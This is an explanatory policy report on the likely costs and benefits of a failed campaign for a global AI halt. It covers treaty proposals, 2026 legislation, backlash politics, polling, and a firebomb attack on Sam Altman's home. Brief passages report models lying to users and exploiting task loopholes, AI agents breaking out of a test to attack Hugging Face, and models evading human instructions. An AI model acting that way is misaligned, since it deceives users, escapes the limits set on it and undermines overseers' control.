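# What happens if a campaign for a global AI halt fails: claimed costs and benefits

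## What is the campaign for a global AI halt, and in what ways can it fail?

The campaign for a global AI halt is a loose grouping of researchers, advocacy organisations, public figures and legislators. They want governments to stop the development of the most capable AI systems in every country until scientists can show that people will keep control of them. The campaign took shape between 2023 and 2026 and has no single leader or text. Hardly anyone inside or outside it expects governments to grant the full demand soon, so the effects of a failed campaign matter. They are a separate question from whether a halt would be wise. Someone who supports a halt might still fear that campaigning for one in vain would make matters worse, for example through a political backlash or lost trust in the people who gave the warning, while someone who opposes a halt might still expect the campaign to leave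 useful oversight behind.

### What campaigners ask for, and why

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Companies train these models by running a learning procedure over vast quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Campaigners care about compute because governments can see it. The chips are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain and fill large buildings, whereas ideas and data spread freely.

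A halt would stop the development of AI systems beyond a set level of capability or compute in every country able to build them. A pause differs in that it ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Pacing is weaker than either, because companies keep training more capable models but deliberately do so more slowly. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He has clarified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

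The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has published the fullest description of a halt. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.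 The halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI. The training limit is lower than what some existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

The case for a halt starts with the fact that companies train modern AI models instead of writing rules for them to follow. Training sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read these to predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their makers' best efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers keep using these methods, they will probably build superintelligence before they solve these problems, which could lead to human extinction. They consider even a 10%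 chance of this unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, assuming someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

The campaign demands a global halt because a company or country that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They present their proposed treaty as an end goal for governments to approach in stages, and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

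Some people who take the danger seriously oppose a halt even if it could work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate, points out that about 170,000 people already die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average and that a superintelligence under human control would extend this to 1,400. Launching at once then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. The model leaves out future generations by design and compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, in most of his models the best choice is to wait months or a few years, ideally once developers have a human-level system to study. His arguments about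 how halts go wrong are worth considering, though he would not want a long halt even if it worked.

### From an open letter to bills, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No such pause took place in those six months. Later demands were longer and broader. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a statement supporting a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public is firmly in favour. MIRI's draft treaty followed in November.

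In 2026 the demand reached legislatures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres. In July the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

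September was the busiest month so far. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on the 23rd, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill combines two separate measures. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break it. The second is a pause on advanced AI, which would end once a new federal department had established safety rules. The House version applies the pause to systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below that threshold, which is ten times MIRI's ceiling.

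The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed his own ban in Britain the same month. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". The American sponsors would also ban any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a developer could break their law with a model that nobody thought could disempower a state.

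People inside the industry asked only for a slowdown. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to lead in building an international body that would deliberately slow AI development. According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the site of a campaign by online video creators for a global slowdown, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies supported that request. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Counting these calls for pacing as part of the campaign for a halt makes it look larger and closer to success than it is. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed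 limiting how far superintelligence may outstrip people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

As of December 2026, no halt is in force and no government has committed to one. The two American bills have not moved past committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill would still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and his administration rejects mandatory licensing of new models. The closest thing to an international agreement is a new US–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents.

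### Three kinds of failure

A campaign for a global halt fails whenever it does not produce a lasting one, and that covers some very different outcomes.

Governments may ignore the call, meaning that they adopt no rule in response. This can happen even if the campaign fills the newspapers and gathers millions of signatures. It is roughly what happened to the 2023 letter.

Governments may instead grant part of the demand, such as a moratorium in one country, a limit on data centres or a set of safety rules. Some campaigners would celebrate this as a victory, and it might be one. Even if Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill unchanged, the restriction would be partial, because the law would bind developers in the United States but commit the government only to seek agreements with other countries.

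The campaign might also win a halt that doesn't last. Governments could sign a treaty and then abandon it after an election, a war or a discovery of cheating, or let it expire before anyone has solved the problem that motivated it. A pause that ends because its condition has been met counts as a success.

The distinction matters because the claimed harms do not all follow from the same outcome. Bostrom's list, the best known, has fourteen ways a pause, or a push for one, could have bad effects besides delaying the benefits of AI. He presents them as one list, and the table sorts them by what must happen before each can occur.

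| What has to happen first | What can then go wrong, after Bostrom |
|---|---|
| The push alone | Nobody heeds the warning, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave it lose credibility |
| The push alone | Governments see how much AI matters strategically and compete harder for it |
| The push alone | Some campaigners turn to extremism or violence, and polarised attitudes block careful policy |
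| The push alone | Supporters of AI close ranks, play down the risk and marginalise safety researchers |
| A partial restriction | Badly designed rules add cost and paperwork and leave the real dangers alone |
| A partial restriction | Development continues underground, or among less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states |
| A partial restriction | An exemption for national security pushes AI work from civilian into military hands |
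| A halt that lapses | The pause came too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one |
| A halt that lapses | Parties to an agreement cheat in secret, or accuse one another of cheating until conflict follows |
| A halt that lapses | Chips and algorithms improve during the pause, and AI leaps ahead when it ends |
| A halt that holds | Recession and pessimism make people fight harder over limited resources |
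| A halt that holds | The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced |
| A halt that holds | Enforcement needs a strong control apparatus, and politics drifts towards totalitarianism |
| A halt that holds | A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban |

This report uses short names for some of these. Discrediting is the loss of trust in people whose warnings seem not to have come true. Backlash is opposition that forms or hardens because of the campaign and extends to other safety policies. Displacement is the movement of restricted work to places or programmes that the restriction does not cover. A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a restriction and becomes available all at once when it ends.

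The last four rows do not belong in an account of failure. A permanent ban and a global control apparatus may be good reasons to doubt that anyone should want a halt, but a campaign that never gets its halt cannot cause them. The economic damage and the longer exposure to other dangers are less clear-cut, because they build up for as long as a halt is in force. A halt that collapsed after five years would have caused five years of each.

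A few other placements are also debatable. If signatories cheat while the treaty stays formally in force, the restriction is only partial in practice. An overhang could also follow from a limit on training in one large country. The four harms attributed to the push alone can accompany any result, because every result begins with a push. For example, a campaign that wins a data-centre moratorium may still have provoked its opponents.

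Sorting the fourteen dangers shows that several exclude one another, so the list is somewhat weaker than its length suggests. The same halt cannot both become a permanent ban and end in a rush of development. As Bostrom himself explains, a strict worldwide regime risks becoming permanent because it leaves nowhere for development to continue, while a leaky one leaves development to the least cooperative states.

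Some of the harms depend on further conditions. People who warn of a catastrophe would be discredited only if their warning went unheeded and no catastrophe followed. After a serious disaster, they would more likely gain trust. The harm from pausing too early rests on Bostrom's view that safety research will advance fastest in the first weeks and months after a human-level system exists, so waiting now achieves less. Someone who doubts that governments could stop at that later point, when the rewards are so close, will not consider an early pause badly timed. The military exemption is a feature of particular laws, and Bostrom grants that an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid it.

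He calls the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible". That is a fair description of the mechanisms he lists, though he gives no probabilities or historical cases for them. He also concedes that a call for a pause might do some good even if it fails. It might bring more money to AI safety research, because funders and companies find research more acceptable than stopping, and it might prompt the world to prepare more seriously for human-level AI. He lists two benefits and fourteen harms, but these counts don't measure how large the effects are. For example, a general increase in seriousness could affect every safety policy at once, whereas an exemption clause matters only if there is a law that contains it.

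### What the campaign caused, and what merely came after it

A side effect of the campaign is a difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and commentators tend to use the situation before the campaign in its place. This gives the wrong answer whenever something else changed in the meantime.

Campaigners had wanted AI companies to slow down since 2023, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that they should. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day. Other events in 2026 may explain this shift better than the campaign does. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked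 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which fits a response to the July attack better than a response to three years of open letters. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes a similar order of events, in which watchdogs had urged a slowdown for years and pressure mounted in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions.

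The campaign may still have had an influence. The head of an AI company has little incentive to credit people who want its main work stopped, so his silence about them is only weak evidence that they had no effect. A warning shot, meaning a serious incident short of catastrophe that changes what the public and governments will accept, may also achieve more when someone has already explained what it is a warning of. Without the letters and the draft treaty, executives and officials might have treated the Hugging Face attack as one more security breach. If so, the incident and the campaign were both necessary, and the result can't be credited to either one alone.

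The incidents also increased support for the campaign. According to Common Dreams, the journalist Stephen Witt wrote in *The New York Times* that they had convinced him of the need for a global pause. One of the creators behind Team Human names the July attack as his reason for signing. The campaign and the companies' caution therefore grew together at least partly because the same events drove both, so that is poor evidence that either influenced the other.

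To use invented numbers, suppose that after the July attack there was already a 60% chance that the big AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices, and that the campaign raised it to 70%. If the companies then let the evaluators in, a supporter who gives the campaign all the credit overstates its effect tenfold, and a sceptic who gives it none, because the attack was the obvious trigger, overlooks the ten-point increase.

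Data centres are a clearer case of events that followed a campaign without being caused by it. Sanders campaigned for a national moratorium in 2026, and that November American voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, which the campaign probably welcomed. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, takes these figures from a count that Tom's Hardware cited, and adds that the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Many of the measures would presumably have passed even if nobody had ever proposed halting AI.

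Claims that the campaign caused harm need the same scrutiny. The US and Chinese governments had commercial and military reasons to compete over AI long before anyone drafted a treaty, so a more intense race in 2027 would not by itself confirm Bostrom's worry about strategic competition. To blame the campaign, a critic would have to show that the governments learned something about the value of AI from its warnings that they had not learned from the companies' announcements.

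Whether a failed campaign was worthwhile also depends on what its organisers and donors would have done without it. Some would have lobbied for compulsory testing or paid for technical research. A failed campaign could be better than doing nothing and still achieve less than the same people would have by asking for something smaller.

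## Does calling for a halt provoke a political backlash?

A campaign for a halt might set back other AI safety policies by creating new opponents of those policies. A testing requirement adds to an AI company's costs, but a halt would end its main business, so the company and its investors have far more reason to organise and spend money against a halt. Politicians who want their support, or who want to look friendly to growth, can then condemn the proposed halt with little political risk. The other policies suffer if these politicians stop distinguishing between people who want AI stopped and people who want it tested, and reject the milder rules as well.

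Parts of this sequence did occur in American politics in 2025 and 2026. Industry donors spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and the president denounced calls for caution. But the halt campaign probably caused little of this. Many of the same companies and politicians were already fighting modest rules before the campaign had any influence in Washington, and commercial interest and rivalry with China were reason enough to do so. Voters have not turned against regulation either. The best evidence for a backlash is that some opponents now talk about a halt, a slowdown and ordinary regulation as if they were the same thing.

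### Leicht's case against the pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, applied the backlash argument to American politics in 2026 in *Press Play To Continue*. He wrote it the week after Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a moratorium on new data centres. He argued to readers who already fear a catastrophe that even they should oppose a pause, because the attempt will probably fail and leave the politics of AI worse.

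Leicht argues that the bill's coalition could put off moderates. Sanders is on the left, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns. Leicht calls this coalition a horseshoe, because the two ends come close together while the middle stays away. Earlier ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit-card interest rates, had little success in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so their sponsors have to win over moderates, who risk looking like radicals if they join this kind of coalition.

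Attacking the bill is also useful to moderates. A senator who wants to propose safety reporting, say, has to convince donors and colleagues that she isn't against growth, and denouncing the moratorium is the easiest way to do so. Leicht reports that Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman repudiated the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". He would prefer governments to introduce reporting duties, whistleblower protections and independent audits. He fears that a fight over a pause will pull these measures into a presidential primary, where nobody will judge them on their technical merits.

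Leicht is probably right that this coalition can't pass a moratorium soon, but it is less clear that the denunciations harm anything else. If a senator attacks the moratorium to make room for her own safety bill, the halt campaign loses a vote, but support for the milder bill may grow. A backlash would require legislators to reject the milder bill too, because it reminds them of the moratorium. Leicht was forecasting this. He names no bill that has been rejected for that reason, and he could hardly have done so a week after the moratorium appeared.

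The phrase "China First" is more worrying than the word "idiocy" because it can be used equally well against any rule that slows American companies down. Democrats who have used it against a data-centre moratorium may find it harder to dismiss when Republicans use it against a testing requirement.

### Opposition that came before the campaign

Campaigners can fairly reply to Leicht that the industry fights modest rules without any provocation from them. Opposition to AI regulation was already strong in 2024, when the campaign for a halt amounted to little more than the 2023 open letter and some small protest groups. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm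 Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

One weakness of this reply is that the bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised a public warning about human extinction in 2023, and opponents used the connection against the bill. The case therefore gives less reason to rule out talk of extinction as a cause of backlash than to rule out the demand for a halt, and a campaign for a halt spreads a good deal of such talk.

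The argument that regulation could hand the advantage to China also predates the bills for a moratorium or a ban. In the summer of 2024, TIME's *Exclusive: Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* described it as a common narrative among technology executives and lobbyists. Vice President JD Vance made the commercial case against regulation at an international summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in Fox News' *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations*.

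Republicans in Congress then added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). States that broke the ban would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

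Supporters of the ban kept trying to pass it. A House bill that September proposed a temporary version, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In November Trump demanded a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called it a "subsidy to Big Tech", according to Fox News. A year later the ban was still a main point of dispute between the AI groups that spent money on the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

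None of the state laws at issue came close to a halt. A company that sells one product in fifty states would want a single, light set of rules even if nobody had ever proposed stopping AI. Hostility to regulation was strong in the industry and the White House in 2025, but the Senate vote shows that it was far from general, since almost no senator would support the ban on the record. Leicht accepts that the populist left and right helped defeat the ban, and explains that it is much easier to rally people to block a law than to pass one.

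### Campaign money and the midterms

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest election fund, is a super PAC, which means it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the fund launched in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of the year. The biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

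It is hard to blame the halt campaign for Leading the Future, because the fund started two months before the public statement against superintelligence and well before any member of Congress proposed a moratorium or a ban. Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had built without facing anything like a campaign for a worldwide halt. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, about three times what Leading the Future spent. An industry will evidently spend heavily on friendly politicians even when its existence isn't threatened.

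Leading the Future also chose which candidates to support or oppose based on their views on ordinary regulation. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the candidates the group had helped by May as opponents of a patchwork of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the spending against him at over $8 million. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The money may not have decided the race, since a rival fund, Public First, spent $15 million supporting him.

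Public First also fits poorly with the backlash argument. It supports candidates who want stricter oversight, and about half of its money came from Anthropic. The argument depends on a threatened industry uniting, but two of the leading AI companies, or people who run them, funded opposite sides. Neither fund wants a halt, and NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI", so their contest is a poor measure of how voters would respond to a candidate who called for one.

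In the midterm elections of November 2026, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, with two of its races not yet called when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In South Carolina it spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. The Intercept's reporter concluded that the industry had cut back once it saw how the public felt.

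Even the victory over Bores lost the fund money and support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the fund. Some of the politicians it supported now favour regulation. Over $2 million of its advertising helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose.

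The Democrats' victory is not clear evidence that voters want AI regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe it as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, and note that Democrats in Texas and Ohio won after campaigning on unease about data centres. But they also mention a strong national swing, which would have helped Democrats whatever they said about AI. Evidence on how much voters cared is mixed. HR NEWS wrote shortly before the election that AI did not rank high among the issues that decide votes, but 56% of respondents in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor".

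The results at least make it unlikely that hostility to AI companies hurt candidates much. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, won decisively and spoke in his victory speech of technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. This weakens one step in Leicht's argument, because condemning a data-centre moratorium is a politically safe signal only where voters don't mind data centres, and many voters turned out to mind them.

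Opponents of regulation can still block it without winning elections. A spokesman for Leading the Future reminded its rivals after the vote that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto any bill that passes.

### How Washington answered the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, the administration and its allies replied within two days.

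WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), an NPR report, says that the president blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On the 14th he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres which pleased only China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also called the danger a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium, saying that "China will overlap us". He said an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would also mean losing the race.

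David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected them of trying to avoid lawsuits. He also accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that he sought rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes similar suspicions from the conservative magazine *National Review*. It also quotes Vance as saying that anyone building Frankenstein should stop.

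Campaigners for a halt did not prompt most of these objections. The charge of regulatory capture only makes sense against companies that would profit from the rules. The argument about China applies to anything that slows American developers, and the industry had been making it for at least two years. The bill to ban superintelligence cannot have provoked these replies either, since Sanders introduced it more than a week later.

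Two details fit the backlash argument better. Johnson spoke against a moratorium when Amodei had asked only for a slower pace, and Trump treated the companies' warnings and the resistance to data centres as one conspiracy. The earlier moratorium bill may have made both responses easier. It is unclear how much difference the bill made, because opponents of a mild proposal can nearly always find an extreme one to compare it with. Johnson's argument did not depend on the comparison, since he thought ordinary regulation would also lose the race.

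Members of Congress reacted in different ways. House Democrats demanded that Johnson cancel a planned recess so that they could pass AI rules. In September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a bill that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their models, which suggests that talk of stopping AI had not made every safety measure unacceptable to Republicans.

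The industry was divided too. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, while Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". By the end of the month, several technology leaders had met Trump at the White House and, by his account, signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

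### What voters think

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and their share was about the same in February and October 2026. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%, with 2% saying AI was advancing too slowly. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow. The rise from 2% to 8% may come from how the questions were asked, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

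The preference for caution dates back to at least 2023. In July of that year, 72% of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, campaigns for caution, but organisations without such an agenda have since got similar answers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

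Support falls when people are asked what governments or companies should do next, and it almost disappears when they are asked about stopping. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults the same week. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of them thought AI should be stopped completely, partly because most believed that the United States must develop it faster than China. Campaigners might object that "stopped completely" overstates what they want, since a halt would leave existing AI in use, but they are still some way from winning public support.

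An unpopular demand can fail without hurting anything else. In a voter backlash, by contrast, people on one side of politics would turn against regulation in general as the campaign grew. The next table compares Democrats and Republicans in four polls, including an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

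| Date and source | Who was asked | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, TIME | 1,040 Americans, for the AI Policy Institute | A "careful controlled approach" is better than going as fast as possible | 75% | 75% |
| April 2025, Eichen and colleagues | A nationally representative sample | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| October 2026, Los Angeles Times | US adults, for AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
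| October 2026, The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults, some questions to half of them | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% |

The measured gap between the parties was zero in 2024 and about 25 points in 2026, but the questions differed a lot. The 2024 question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people in either party would reject. The two questions about regulation are more alike, and between them the Republican figure stayed at 54% while the Democratic figure rose by 14 points.

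A backlash would produce the opposite. The gap seems to have widened because Democrats became keener on regulation. Some of that is probably a reaction to Trump, since the later question asked whether his government was doing enough and 92% of Democrats disapproved of how he handled AI. Polarisation could still become a problem. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, Republican legislators may oppose it out of party loyalty even though their voters don't. In April 2026, about equal shares of Americans trusted each party to handle AI. By October, 26% trusted Democrats and 19% trusted Republicans, while half trusted neither.

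### Violence and threats

Bostrom also lists extremism and violence among the possible effects of pushing for a pause. In the most serious documented case, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. In June, police were looking for a woman who might have helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The case had not reached trial by July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that new details about the accused man's mental health came out at that court appearance.

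He had a thin connection to the campaign. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes essays in which he predicted that AI would wipe out humanity and wrote about a warrior willing to kill for his ideas. He had also joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages in roughly two years and took no other part in its work.

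PauseAI condemned the attack and banned his account. Another group, Stop AI, said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. PauseAI also argued that peaceful campaigns make such attacks less likely, because people with the same fears and no outlet for them might act alone. That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it, because the accused man had found a peaceful group and, if the police are right, turned to violence anyway.

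It is equally hard to show that he would have done nothing without the campaign. Anyone who reads the news can also come across warnings of extinction from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%.

Activists have also broken the law in ways that nobody should count as violence. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before they were removed. Sit-ins are an ordinary protest tactic, but an opponent who wants to portray the whole campaign as dangerous could easily mention the students and the firebomb together.

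The Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home has had no visible effect on policy so far. Altman asked both sides to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but in the same blog post he called people's anxiety about AI justified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). Five months later he endorsed a slowdown. An attack that killed someone could have a very different effect, especially if the killer had been an active member of a campaign group.

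## Do warnings that go unheeded discredit concern about AI?

A campaign for a halt can also lose the public's trust even if its opponents do nothing. If companies carry on and no catastrophe follows, fewer people may listen the next time. Bostrom expects this would also make later calls for any kind of AI safety work harder to take seriously.

A warning should lose more trust the sooner and more confidently its authors expected disaster. Most of the prominent warnings about AI have been cautious or vague enough that several years without a disaster don't disprove them. There is also little sign that the failure of the 2023 open letter made Americans less worried about AI. A more immediate problem in 2026 was that some of the loudest warnings came from the heads of AI companies, whose motives many people doubt.

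### Ignored warnings and early pauses

Besides ignored warnings, Bostrom's list includes a pause that comes too early, looks pointless and puts people off a later one. If companies keep building more capable models after a warning is ignored and nothing terrible happens, that is some reason to think the models were safer than the campaigners feared. But people learn almost nothing from a pause in which nothing terrible happens, because the campaigners would have predicted that too. Calling the pause pointless would therefore be a mistake, though an understandable one, since people would have lost economic growth and seen no benefit.

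An early pause could also make voters unwilling to accept another one, even if they still trusted the people who had recommended it. A campaign that governments ignore, by contrast, can only harm the reputation of the people who gave the warning and of the ideas they are known for.

### What quiet years should do to belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that someone warning of catastrophe is right. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no catastrophe can happen if the warner is wrong. Let q be the probability of getting through the years so far without a catastrophe if the warner is right. If no catastrophe has happened, Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on evidence, gives the listener's new probability that the warner is right as 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5), which simplifies to q / (1 + q).

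Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is right. If the warning was of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.9 to the power of 0.3, or about 97%. After three such years, the listener's belief should fall from 50% to 0.97 / 1.97, or about 49%. If the warning was instead of a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of two years without one is 25%, so after two such years belief should fall to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

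| What the warner claimed | Belief after 2 quiet years | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| A 70% chance within a decade | 44% | 41% | 23% |
| An even chance every year | 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

The middle row is close to a claim by Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI. According to The Week, he put the risk that AI will kill everyone at 70% unless governments regulate it or the industry slows down together. If he meant within a decade, three years without such a catastrophe should lower a listener's confidence in him by less than ten percentage points. The drop should be even smaller if he expects the danger to grow as AI improves, because most of the risk would then fall in the later years.

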